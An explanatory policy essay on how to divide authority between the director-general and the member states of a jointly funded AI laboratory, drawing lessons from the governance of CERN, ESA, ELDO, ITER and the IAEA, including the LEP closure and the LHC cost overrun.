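# How much authority the director-general of a joint AI laboratory should have against its member states

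## What a director-general and a council each decide

An international organisation usually divides authority between a director-general, the appointed head who runs it and represents it legally, and a council of member-state representatives, which supervises the director-general. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has this structure, as do the European Space Agency (ESA) and ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a Board of Governors does the council's work.

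Governments that fund an AI laboratory together would face the same division of decisions, including which models the laboratory trains, whom it hires and who runs it. If the member states kept all of these decisions, they would have to negotiate each research choice, which would slow the laboratory's work. Handing every decision to the director-general would leave them paying for a technology of great economic and military value that they did not control.

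### Joint AI labs and the talks between governments

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states own and fund and that develops advanced AI models itself. None appears to have been operating in early December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), EFAI will be a non-profit lab that publishes its science openly and takes on research too slow to pay off for venture capital and too large for universities. It is to start with more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including the German IT company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million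 hours of processor time a year on public computers, equal to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously. Such computing time is an in-kind contribution, meaning one made in components, services or staff instead of money.

EFAI has no legal body yet, but its founders want to make it a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU states pool resources for shared digital projects. Eight states and the European Commission used this form for the Commission's education consortium. In an EDIC, an assembly of the members takes the main decisions and appoints a director. EFAI already has an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) lists Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, among its members. EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries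 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Whether it will be a joint AI lab in the full sense depends partly on how much say the private partners get.

The motive for such projects grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions. It reports that some governments and analysts now favour pooling resources to build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Others want national models, faster adoption of existing ones, or control of some part of the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. The case for pooling is largely about scale. *A Blueprint for Multinational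 Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It names CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a partnership.

Most government discussion of international AI institutions is not about a joint laboratory. On 22 September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance, which would resemble the IAEA more than CERN. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. France is a founder of EFAI but did not join the call, while Germany, Finland and the Netherlands joined both. Britain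 has offered to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but this means sharing lessons about testing models, not running a common laboratory.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different plans. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, discusses a body for safety research that would probably not control the most capable systems and would have to learn about them from companies. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours exploring a merger of frontier AI efforts into a single, highly secure project. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has designed a laboratory for European states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. What a director-general would control depends on the plan.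 The head of a safety institute would control a research agenda but depend on companies for access to the most capable systems, whereas the head of a merged frontier project would control some of the most powerful models in existence. Member states would have far more reason to watch the second closely.

### Why states delegate, and what they fear

Political scientists describe the relation between a council and its director as delegation. The states, called principals, hand decisions to the director, their agent, whose aims may differ from theirs. States usually delegate because an agent can do something that they cannot do well together.

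The plainest reason to let the director-general run the research is speed, since a council that meets a few times a year cannot supervise experiments that finish in weeks. For the same reason, CFG argues against decisions by consensus and for an executive team that has built a research institute quickly before. Its model is partly Matt Clifford's leadership in founding Britain's AI Safety Institute, but that institute answered to one government. A director with seven governments behind the project cannot rely on the backing of a single prime minister when members disagree.

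States also delegate because they lack the knowledge to decide. Even at CERN, where one of each country's two council delegates represents scientific interests, the council leaves the design of experiments to physicists. States delegate, too, because rivals often trust a common official more than they trust each other. If a German ministry lent its computers to a joint lab, it would accept the director's division of the processor time more readily than a French ministry's.

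Giving a director-general authority is risky because the director and the member states may want different things. A scientist at the head of an AI lab may want above all to publish a breakthrough first, while the governments may care more about secrecy, safety or contracts for their own companies. These differences can do harm mainly because the council cannot see everything the director does. The director learns first how a training run is going and what the safety tests found, chooses which options reach the council, and can present a favoured plan as the only workable one.

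A second danger is capture, in which the director serves one member or one company at the expense of the rest. The state that pays the most, hosts the buildings or lends key staff has obvious ways to influence the director. Chatham House regards CERN's council as a guard against this, since each state has one vote and no single member can dominate. It cites the council's suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022, but this is weak evidence, because Russia had no vote and the members could act against it without confronting one of their own. Equal votes also do not stop a large contributor from pressuring the director in private.

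Chatham House also worries about companies, because their AI research has far outpaced the public sector's and a public institute would need their cooperation. EFAI will have this problem directly, because one of its founding partners, AMD, sells the kind of processors an AI lab buys. A director who depends on AMD's money might find it hard to choose a competitor's processors.

If a director is easy to dismiss, the members can remove one who goes astray, but a dominant state can also use the threat of dismissal to pressure an honest one. A director whom nobody can dismiss is safe from such threats but free to ignore the members' legitimate wishes. Much of the disagreement over how strong a director should be is about which of these failures is more likely.

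### The instruments of control

Councils have seven main ways to control a director-general. The examples come from existing organisations, including the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons.

| Instrument | What the member states decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who becomes director-general, and for how long | The IAEA's Board appoints its director-general for four years, with the approval of the conference of all members. |
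| Renewal | Whether the director serves a further term | CERN's council gave Fabiola Gianotti a second five-year term, which began in 2021. |
| Removal | Whether the director leaves before the term ends | The OPCW's member states dismissed José Bustani in 2002. |
| Budget | How much money the organisation receives, and for what | Ministers from ESA's member states meet about every three years to pledge funds. |
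| Programme approval | Which large research or construction projects go ahead | CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. |
| Senior staffing | Who fills the posts just below the director | ITER's council appoints senior staff whom the director-general proposes. |
| Reporting | What the director must disclose, and how often | The IAEA's director-general reports to the Board on inspections in Iran. |

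A council's powers over the director-general differ in how precisely it can use them. Removal is drastic and public, so member states seldom attempt it. A budget cut punishes the whole laboratory for the conduct of its head. Programme approval is more precise, but it suits projects that take years to plan, such as a particle collider, better than research that changes direction every few months. The decision on whether to renew the director-general's term lets members apply pressure without an open quarrel, because they can choose another candidate without accusing anyone.

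The council's other checks on the director-general all depend on reporting. A council cannot refuse a second term over a safety failure it never heard about. Because the reports usually come from the director-general, whom they are meant to keep in check, councils also rely on outside auditors and expert reviews.

Every instrument except reporting also needs enough states to agree to use it. The blocking minority, the smallest number of members whose opposition or absence defeats a decision, therefore matters as much as the list of powers. Suppose seven states run a lab, each with one vote, and dismissing the director takes two-thirds of all members. Five states must vote for dismissal, so a director whom three states support is safe. Weighted voting, in which votes count in proportion to a measure such as financial contribution, can let one or two large funders protect the director. Governments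 know that these details matter. When the EU prepared rules for AI gigafactories, which are large shared computing centres, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2025) adjusted the participating states' voting rights on the governing board to fit the new tasks.

### The rule against outside instructions

The founding texts of CERN, ITER and the IAEA forbid the director-general and staff, in nearly the same words, to seek or accept instructions from any government or other authority outside the organisation. They also require member states to respect the international character of these officials' duties and not to try to influence them. The United Nations Charter of 1945 has a similar article for the Secretary-General.

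The rule lets governments bind the director only through decisions their representatives make together in the council. For example, a French delegate may vote for such a decision, but a French minister may not directly ask the director to give a contract to a particular French company.

A rule against taking instructions from governments does not ensure that a director is loyal to the organisation. An instruction given by telephone leaves little evidence. If it comes to light, the council must decide how to respond, and the offending state has a vote there. A government can also apply pressure without giving an instruction, by delaying its contribution, hinting at its view of a second term or holding out the prospect of a good post at home. A director who wants to stay in favour may guess what a powerful member wants and do it unasked. Staff seconded from a member state may expect to return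 to the ministry that sent them.

The director's loyalty therefore depends on arrangements outside the rule, such as how long the term lasts, whether it can be renewed, who pays the director's salary and what majority is needed for dismissal. Chatham House argues that CERN's legal immunities and direct government contributions make it better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. The argument is stronger for immunities, which keep a single state's courts and police from interfering in the organisation's work. Direct contributions remove the need to please private donors, but they leave the laboratory vulnerable if a finance ministry pays late.

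If a joint lab has private founders, a ban on outside instructions might not cover a company with a seat on the governing body, because that company is arguably no longer an outside authority. The founders could extend the ban to instructions from any single member or partner acting on its own.

### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the freedom to act that the founding treaty gives the director-general. Actual independence is the freedom the director has in practice, which depends on money, staff, information and political pressure. A director can have more or less freedom in practice than the treaty gives. ITER's director-general formally heads the project, but the members make most of the reactor's parts at home and deliver them as in-kind contributions, so the director cannot simply order a late supplier to hurry. The IAEA's Board has close legal control over its director-general,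 but few individual governments can match the influence of the director's public findings about a country's nuclear activities.

A joint AI laboratory could have the same problem with computing power that ITER has with components. The director might have full authority to choose experiments but still have to wait for processors in national computing centres that other users also need. A member state could then slow the laboratory down without a vote, by giving the laboratory's work low priority. The director would be in a stronger position if the states committed a fixed number of computing hours in advance and let the laboratory decide how to use them.

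Difficulty recruiting staff could also weaken the director's authority over member states. Chatham House expects that a public institute without access to the most capable systems would struggle to attract some researchers. A director who cannot recruit on the open market must rely more on staff lent by member states, which could recall them.

The director-general usually has an advantage over the council because of better information. The staff who train a model know more about its abilities and faults than any delegate who reads a summary three months later. The council can narrow that gap by hiring its own technical advisers, but they would need access to the models, and the director-general may have good security reasons to restrict it.

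## CERN: a scientist in charge of a programme that states approve

Under CERN's founding treaty, the member states take most of the large decisions. The director-general manages the laboratory, proposes what it should do next and carries out the programmes the Council approves. CERN is nevertheless known for having a powerful scientist in charge, which is one reason several AI proposals borrow its name.

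### What the convention gives the Council

The basic rules are in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which the member states amended in 1971. Article II limits CERN to fundamental research, bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. It also divides the work into programmes, such as the construction and operation of a particular accelerator. A new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council defines each programme when it approves it, including the administrative and financial arrangements, and any later change to the definition needs the same majority.

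Under Article V, the Council sets policy in "scientific, technical and administrative matters", adopts the budget and decides how many staff the laboratory needs. Each state has one vote, although richer states pay more, and a state that owes more than about two years of contributions loses its vote. Most other decisions need only a simple majority, but in practice the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

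Under Article VI, the Council appoints the director-general for a fixed period by a two-thirds majority of all members, and can dismiss them by the same majority. The director-general reports to the Council every year and attends its meetings without a vote. The director-general can act for CERN in matters beyond running the laboratory and representing it legally only if the Council delegates that authority, which also requires two-thirds of all members.

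Formally the Council also appoints and dismisses all staff, on the director-general's recommendation, but it can delegate this power to the director-general or to a committee. It has kept the power over senior posts. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* explains that the Council appoints the directors and department heads whom the director-general proposes. Senior appointments therefore need the agreement of both the director-general and the states. The director-general has much more control over the rest of the staff, who numbered about 3,200 in 2017.

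In the rules of procedure that took effect in July 2023, CERN (2023) lists the majority that each kind of decision requires.

| Decision | Member states that must agree |
|---|---|
| Admitting a new member state | All |
| Adopting a new programme | Two-thirds of all members |
| Appointing or dismissing the director-general and senior staff | Two-thirds of all members |
| Delegating further authority to the director-general | Two-thirds of all members |
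| Cooperation agreements with states and intergovernmental organisations | Two-thirds of all members |
| Adopting the budget | Two-thirds of members voting |
| Matters with no special rule | More than half of members voting |

The same rules give the director-general considerable influence over what the Council discusses. The director-general is the Council's secretary, helps its president prepare the agenda and attends even its closed sessions. Most proposals come from the director-general or the Council's committees. A member state that wants its own paper on the agenda must ask the president and the director-general in writing at least a month ahead.

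### Scientists in the Council and its committees

Each member state sends two delegates to the Council, one scientific and one from the government's administration. They share a single vote, so a country's physicists have a say in its position before the Council meets. The director-general can appeal to delegates who understand the research and want it to succeed.

Two committees prepare most of the Council's decisions. The Scientific Policy Committee judges the merit of the projects that physicists propose and recommends priorities. Its members elect new members, whom the Council then appoints. The Council appoints them for their scientific standing, regardless of nationality, and some come from outside the member states. The Finance Committee, made up of officials from national administrations, advises on the budget and approves contract awards. If it declines to support a proposal that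 needs its recommendation, the Council must send the proposal back for a second attempt before voting.

People also move between these bodies and the management. Luciano Maiani, the Italian physicist who led CERN from 1999 to 2003, had already served on the Scientific Policy Committee, in Italy's delegation and as president of the Council. He was in charge during the two episodes that best show how the rules work under pressure.

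### The closure of LEP

The Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP) was CERN's main machine in the 1990s. It occupied a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN needed for LEP's successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). CERN's *LEP to run in 2000* (1998) records that the Council agreed in June 1998 to run LEP for one extra year, in 2000, and that some member states paid additional contributions for it. The approved plan was to close LEP after that.

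In the summer of 2000, one of LEP's four experiments recorded a few collisions that might have produced a Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory of particle physics. The particle's apparent mass was about 115 gigaelectronvolts, close to the highest that LEP could reach. The management extended the run from the end of September to 2 November, and in the last weeks a second experiment recorded a promising collision of a different type. The physicists then asked to run LEP for another year.

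Running LEP for another year would have forced CERN to halt the LHC excavations, which were due to break into LEP's tunnel early in 2001, and to compensate the contractors. Maiani and Cashmore (2022), in *Higgs10*, put the total cost at about 120 million Swiss francs. Roger Cashmore was CERN's research director at the time.

The committee that supervised LEP's experiments met on 3 November. According to CERN's *Minutes of the 56th meeting* (2000), the combined signal had a significance of 2.9 sigma, so background events alone would produce such an excess about 0.2% of the time. Physicists normally require 5 sigma to announce a discovery. The committee cautiously put the chance that the particle was real at about one in two. If it was real and had a mass of 115 GeV, another year would probably raise the signal to 5.3 sigma, but there was roughly a 20% chance that the mass was slightly too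 high for that. The committee concluded that an extension would be justified if LEP were the only consideration, but its members could not agree to recommend one because of the possible damage to the LHC.

Maiani was more pessimistic than the committee. On 4 November he wrote to the chair of the Scientific Policy Committee that CERN might find itself a year later with only 3.5 to 4 sigma, worse finances and a delayed LHC. "I am not going to go this way," he added. In a much later interview, *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), he said that LEP would have needed four or five more years to reach 5 sigma. This does not match the committee's estimate at the time.

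Maiani had apparently made up his mind before all his advisers had reported. Three committees met between 3 and 7 November without reaching agreement, according to the New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics*. One LEP physicist had heard that the most influential of them, the Research Board, split nine to nine with one abstention, but CERN would not confirm this. Maiani and his directors then made the decision themselves and announced on 8 November that LEP had shut down for good.

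Many staff were furious, partly because technical staff had learned of the closure from a press release, according to Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000). The staff association, which represented over 70% of employees, accused Maiani of acting "on the sly" and of no longer listening to scientists. Swissinfo reported that 1,400 people had signed an appeal against the closure. The leaders of the LHC project and of one of its largest experiments supported Maiani.

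The member states' representatives took up the matter on 17 November in the Committee of Council, which at the time prepared the Council's decisions. By Maiani's account, he had offered to take the risk of another year if the states supplied the 120 million francs, and they had told him to find the money himself. CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001) reports that the committee noted the scientists' divided views and, "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", supported the director-general. Physics World described this as a failure to agree that left Maiani's decision standing, and Swissinfo's *Scientists fail to block closure of particle accelerator* called it a ratification; the committee's wording fits both descriptions.

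The full Council had even less to decide. CERN's management had promised, in *LEP shuts down after eleven years of forefront research* (2000), to ask the Council in December to confirm the start of dismantling. Yet Swissinfo reported that the management had ordered the work to begin in the week after the November meeting. CERN (2000) described the dismantling as already under way when the Council met on 15 December, and listed no vote on it among the session's decisions. Maiani recalls that the Council formally approved the closure at that session, but any approval then came after the work had started.

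In closing LEP, Maiani was following the programme the Council had approved, although he appeared to be overruling the laboratory. His opponents needed the Council to change that programme and pay for the change, so he would get his way if the Council did nothing. If the Council had originally scheduled LEP to run through 2001, Maiani would have had to ask for a change.

Later results supported Maiani's scientific judgement. By the spring of 2001 a more careful analysis had reduced the signal to 2.3 sigma, and in 2012 the LHC's experiments found the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV, beyond LEP's reach. The discovery did not settle the staff association's separate complaint about how he had reached the decision.

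### The LHC cost crisis of 2001

The Council had always been more cautious about the LHC's cost than about its science. Maiani's predecessor, Chris Llewellyn Smith, won approval for the collider in December 1994 only by proposing a reduced version with two-thirds of the magnets, while CERN sought outside money for the rest. Japan, the United States and others contributed. In 1996 Germany, under financial strain after reunification, asked to pay less, and other members insisted that any reduction apply to everyone. That December the Council approved the full collider but cut CERN's budget by between 600 and 700 million francs over the construction period. Llewellyn Smith accepted the cuts and promised to find savings later, but according to Maiani, everybody then forgot about the problem.

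In the summer of 2001, companies bid about 30% more than CERN had expected for the main magnets of the Large Hadron Collider. Luciano Maiani, the director-general, ordered a review of everything the project would need. On 19 September he told the Finance Committee that the machine would cost about 480 million francs more than planned, an increase of 18%. Computing, detectors and other items that nobody had properly costed brought the overrun to 850 million francs. Maiani also included future research, which took the figure above one billion. The Dutch delegate immediately asked him to resign.

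The review also uncovered spending that Maiani says he had not known about. The LHC's project leader, Lyn Evans, had spent 120 million francs on prototypes with Llewellyn Smith's permission, and the money had ended up in the collider's costs instead of the laboratory's general budget. A director-general can thus be poorly informed about a large project, just as the Council is about the director-general's work.

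Maiani apologised to the Finance Committee in November and accepted full responsibility. Delegates had been discussing an outside review, and he came to support one, although he saw that it might put the management under external control. On 14 December the Council approved his proposal for an External Review Committee, according to CERN (2001). Its chair was Robert Aymar, a French expert on superconducting magnets who was leading the ITER project at the time. Aymar chose the other eight members from the states' nominations, combining physicists with specialists in finance and management. The committee reported directly to the Council. The Council also froze 53 million francs, or 5% of the 2002 budget, until it had seen the management's new plans.

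The reviewers reported in June 2002 that the LHC's design was excellent, but they found "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting (CERN 2002). According to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002), they squarely blamed the laboratory's managers. Maiani gives more weight to the cuts of 1996, though he concedes that CERN had agreed to build the collider within the reduced budget. The two explanations are compatible, because the Council had set a tight budget and the managers had accepted it without a reliable way of checking whether they could keep to it.

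The Council accepted the committee's recommendations and tightened its supervision. CERN had to adopt earned-value reporting, which compares the money a project has spent with the work it has completed, and to count staff salaries in the cost of each project for the first time. The management had to produce a timetable for the reforms by September and a complete financial plan for the LHC by December (CERN, 2002). The Council released the last of the frozen money and began work on an independent audit committee. A working group drafted the committee's terms of reference in *Establishment of an Audit Committee* (CERN, 2002). CERN still has an Audit Committee, and its chair attends even the Council's closed sessions.

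Much of the cost fell on CERN's other research. The management moved 500 million francs to the LHC, planned to shut two older accelerators for all of 2005 and stopped most work on future machines. Alvaro De Rújula, a theorist at CERN, warned that such cuts "may be suicidal". Maiani also postponed the LHC's start by two years, to 2007, which spread the cost over more annual budgets. The Council approved the new plan in December 2002 and authorised a loan of €300 million from the European Investment Bank.

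Maiani kept his post until his term ended. He had told the Council early in 2002 that he did not want an extension, because his wife was seriously ill, so the member states never had to decide whether to refuse him one because of the overrun. They chose Aymar, who had led the review, as his successor. The Council had regained control of the project through a frozen share of the budget, outside experts and a series of deadlines, without using its power of dismissal.

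### The next collider and the Mistral agreement

The British physicist Mark Thomson succeeded Fabiola Gianotti as director-general in January 2026. The largest question during his term is what CERN should build after the LHC. One proposal is the Future Circular Collider, which would need a new tunnel several times longer than LEP's. Thomson can commission studies, argue for a design and look for partners outside Europe, as Llewellyn Smith did for the LHC. But the Council approves the European strategy for particle physics, which sets the field's priorities. A new collider would also be a new programme, which needs the votes of two-thirds of all members.

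Thomson's authority over smaller commitments is less clear. On 15 October 2026 CERN and the French AI company Mistral announced a statement of intent to form a long-term partnership. They plan to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated collisions. The model would identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate new detectors. Constantin (2026) notes in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* that the partners disclosed no budget or timeline.

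It is not publicly known who authorised the statement. CERN quoted its chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, in its announcement but did not name the signatory or mention the Council. Article VIII of the convention appears to require the member states' approval, because it allows CERN to cooperate with "other organizations and institutions" only after a vote of two-thirds of all members. Read literally, "institutions" could include a company.

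The Council seems to read Article VIII more narrowly. In its list of majorities, the entry for the article covers only cooperation with states and intergovernmental organisations. If the article covers nothing else, the director-general could approve a partnership with Mistral as CERN's legal representative or under a general delegation. The Council may also have discussed the plan in private, since its papers on relations with other institutions can be confidential. A statement of intent that involves no money probably commits CERN to very little, but a later contract to buy computing power or services from Mistral could involve the Finance Committee.

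This uncertainty does little harm at a physics laboratory, but it would matter more at a joint AI lab. An agreement with a company such as Mistral might determine who can use the lab's models, and member states would probably want to vote on that before anyone signed.

### How strong the director-general is

Little of the director-general's strength comes from the powers the convention grants. The Council controls policy, programmes, the budget and senior appointments, and it can dismiss the director-general. The convention helps mainly by making approved programmes hard to change. Once two-thirds of the members have adopted a project and its definition, a few dissatisfied states cannot easily change it, and the director-general can spend years carrying it out. Five successive directors-general worked on the LHC between its conception and the discovery of the Higgs boson.

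The record also suggests that directors-general have less influence when they need money. Maiani got his way on LEP, where scientists disagreed about how to carry out an approved plan. But Carlo Rubbia, who led CERN before Llewellyn Smith, failed to get the LHC approved. Llewellyn Smith had to accept first a smaller machine and then a smaller budget, and Maiani had to submit to an outside review before the Council approved his rescue plan.

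Much of the director-general's remaining freedom comes from the member states' shared scientific aims. They all want CERN to make discoveries, and they all benefit from a discovery because CERN publishes it. The quarrel over LEP mainly divided groups of physicists rather than countries, so no government had a strong national reason to overrule Maiani. Germany still demanded cuts in 1996, but that dispute was over how much to pay and left the choice of experiments to CERN.

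The ban on military work very likely helps the director-general, though its effect is harder to measure because CERN has never operated without it. A government has less reason to supervise a laboratory closely when the research has no direct military use and everyone can read the results. The convention also allows member states to withhold any information they consider important to their security. This exception seldom matters in particle physics, but at a joint AI lab it could matter every week, for example when the director-general asked for data on cyberattacks to test a model. A lab that copied CERN's articles word for word might therefore have a much weaker director-general than CERN does.

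## ESA: a strong executive whose programmes each state can decline to fund

The director-general of the European Space Agency has clear command of the organisation but much less control over its money. European governments chose this arrangement after the failure of the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), in which six of them and Australia tried to build a satellite launcher. ELDO had a secretary-general and a secretariat, but national governments ran almost all the technical work.

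### ELDO: one rocket under several managements

According to *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000), ELDO grew out of Britain's search for partners to help turn its cancelled Blue Streak missile into a civilian launcher. The governments agreed on a three-stage rocket called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage and 38.79% of the money, France the second stage and 23.93%, and West Germany the third stage and 22.01%. Italy built a test satellite, Belgium and the Netherlands built ground and radio equipment, and Australia provided the launch site at Woomera.

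Each government managed its own part of the rocket, and national agencies placed the contracts with their own companies. The secretariat could only coordinate them. At the Council's first meeting, in May 1964, the British official who had chaired the preparations warned that the secretariat's lack of real powers was making a difficult task harder. Costs were already climbing, from the $196 million the governments had planned to spend to $626 million by July 1966, including an upgraded version of the rocket.

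Britain threatened to leave that year, arguing that Europa would be obsolete and uncompetitive by the time it flew. Its partners persuaded it to stay by cutting its share of the costs to 27% and capping future spending. They also agreed that each state's companies should receive work worth at least 80% of what the state paid. ELDO appointed project directors to strengthen the secretariat, but the governments kept control of their own stages of the rocket.

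ELDO never put a satellite into orbit. Britain had largely developed its stage of the rocket before ELDO existed, and that stage worked well on most flights. The French stage failed to ignite in August 1967 and failed to separate from the British one four months later. In November 1968 the first two stages worked as planned, but the German stage stopped five seconds after ignition. The upgraded rocket, Europa II, took off from French Guiana on 5 November 1971 and flew normally for 130 seconds. Then several faults occurred at once, including a failure of the guidance computer, and the rocket broke up 20 seconds later.

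General Robert Aubinière, head of the French space agency, led the inquiry into the 1971 failure. His 1972 report mainly blamed the secretariat's limited technical authority. Nobody at ELDO was in charge of the whole rocket, many contracts lacked complete specifications, and company engineers treated ELDO's staff as bureaucrats. The guidance computer was a prototype from a fighter-aircraft project, which had since replaced it.

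The inquiry found some of the worst faults inside the German stage. Two German companies, MBB and ERNO, had built the electrical systems of its upper and lower sections, and the wiring between them broke elementary rules, such as keeping weak signals away from power lines. Both companies worked for the same German consortium, so the division of work between countries cannot explain all the faults. The inquiry also criticised the secretariat's muddled organisation.

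Aubinière recommended turning ELDO's secretariat into a central technical authority that could impose its decisions on contractors. He stood to gain from a stronger secretariat because he was about to become secretary-general, but the launch record supports his diagnosis. A joint AI lab could repeat ELDO's mistake if one member state prepared the training data, another trained the model and a third tested it, with nobody in charge of the whole project.

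### How opting out became a right

ELDO also suffered because states could withdraw from a plan they disliked only by disrupting the budget. In December 1968 Britain declared itself "not interested" in a revised programme and said it therefore did not have to pay its full share. Italy took the same position. The Council could not adopt a budget for 1969, and ELDO had to release money one month at a time until ministers reached a compromise in April.

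The governments solved this problem with two package deals, in 1971 and 1973, that laid the basis for ESA. All members would pay for a common science programme, and each could choose which other programmes to join, as ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency* explains. This let countries with different aims stay in one organisation. Germany wanted to work with the United States and led the push for Spacelab, a laboratory that flew on NASA's Space Shuttle. France wanted a European launcher and offered to pay about 60% of the cost of what became Ariane.

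### What Article XII gives the director-general

ESA replaced ELDO and its sister organisation for space science. Its founding treaty, which the United Nations published as *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983), dates from May 1975 and came into force in 1980. Article XII makes the director-general ESA's chief executive officer and legal representative. The director-general must follow the Council's directives and take "all measures necessary" to manage the agency, carry out its programmes and achieve its purpose. The director-general therefore does not need separate authorisation for each task, though the Council can issue a directive on any of them.

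Article XII also gives the director-general authority over all of ESA's establishments, whatever country they are in, and over visiting non-staff scientists while they work there. An annex on industrial policy lets the director-general award most contracts without asking the Council again. For large contracts, the Council must first approve the plan for choosing a supplier, and the director-general must go back to the Council if the best offer conflicts with its instructions. At ELDO, by contrast, national agencies placed the contracts.

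The Council appoints the director-general for "a defined period" by a two-thirds majority of all member states and can dismiss the director-general by the same majority, much as at CERN. The convention does not fix the length of the term or require the Council to give a reason for dismissal. The Council also appoints and dismisses senior managers by a two-thirds majority of all members, but only on the director-general's recommendation. The director-general appoints all other staff. All appointments depend on qualifications, but must also take into account "an adequate distribution of posts" among the members' nationals.

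Josef Aschbacher, the director-general, filled four senior posts this way in 2026. In June the Council approved his choices for finance and for strategy and legal affairs. The new finance director, Christine Klein, had led Germany's delegation to ESA's industrial policy committee, according to ESA (2026). In October the Council approved a Polish manager, Andrzej Banasiak, to run commercialisation, and Nicolaus Hanowski to run space operations. Germany is ESA's largest contributor, and Poland had recently raised its payments sharply, but both appointees had long experience in the field. Public announcements of approved candidates cannot show whether governments pressed for them or privately rejected others.

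### Mandatory and optional programmes

Most limits on the director-general come from the rules on money rather than from Article XII. ESA's mandatory activities include basic research, studies of future projects and the science programme, which builds spacecraft for astronomy and for exploring the solar system. Every member pays for them in proportion to its national income, but none pays more than a quarter of the total. The member states set the budget unanimously for five years at a time and review it after three, so a single government can block an increase. A committee of member states makes many of the decisions about the science programme, including some that a director-general might have expected to make.

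Everything else is optional, including launchers, Earth observation, navigation, telecommunications and human spaceflight. About 80% of the budget that Aschbacher proposed in 2025 was for optional programmes, according to ISS Tracker's *ESA on good track to secure funding despite notes of caution*. Once the Council has accepted an optional programme, any state has three months to declare that it is not interested. The remaining states agree on a timetable, a budget ceiling called the financial envelope and each state's share of the cost. They can base the shares on national income or agree on a different split, and in practice the shares differ widely.

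| Decision | Who votes | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year budget for mandatory activities | All members | All |
| Content of the science programme | All members | More than half of all members |
| Accepting an optional programme | All members | More than half of all members |
| Annual budget of an optional programme | Participants | Two-thirds of participants |
| Starting a new phase of an optional programme, or ending it early | Participants | Two-thirds of participants, paying at least two-thirds of the contributions |
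| Cooperation with outside governments and organisations | All members | All |

A state that stays out of a programme has no vote on matters that concern only that programme. This protects the director-general from governments that would delay a project they are not paying for. It also gives the paying states more influence, because starting a new phase requires the support of states that provide two-thirds of the money. One or two large contributors can therefore block a new phase.

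Any participant may also withdraw from a programme once the total cost overrun passes 20% of the envelope, though it still owes its share of spending already authorised. The 18% rise in the cost of CERN's collider in 2001 would have fallen just short of this limit. An ESA director-general who manages a project badly can therefore lose its funders one at a time, even if no majority wants to stop it.

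An ESA member that dislikes a new programme can decline to pay for it without persuading anyone else, so the director-general must win over each finance ministry separately. The opponents of LEP's closure at CERN, by contrast, needed the Council to act.

A joint AI lab could use optional programmes for specialised work, such as a drug-discovery model that only some members wanted. They would work less well for training one general model, since every member could use it, including those that had not paid. ESA guarantees a programme's products only to the states that helped fund it, and an AI lab would need a similar rule about access.

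### The return of contracts to the states that pay

Governments are more willing to pay for ESA's programmes when the money comes back to their own companies. Under the convention, a state's return coefficient is its share of the value of all contracts divided by its share of all contributions, and the ideal is 1. The original text set a minimum of 0.8, the same proportion ELDO's ministers had agreed on in 1966, and gave technologically interesting work extra weight in the calculation.

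If a country provides 10% of ESA's contributions but its companies receive 7% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.7. If the coefficient is still below the minimum at the formal review held every three years, the director-general must propose ways to correct it within a year. If that fails, the director-general must make new proposals that put the country's claim ahead of ESA's normal rules for awarding contracts.

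The rule limits the director-general's power to choose contractors, one of the most important powers of the office. The cheapest or best bidder may come from a country that has already had its share, and a director-general who keeps choosing such bidders will eventually have to compensate other member states. But the rule also helps the director-general raise money. A minister who contributes €100 million to a launcher can tell voters that most of it will pay for jobs at home. An AI lab would have less to offer in return, because much of its budget would probably go to chips from companies outside its member states.

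### The 2025 ministerial meeting

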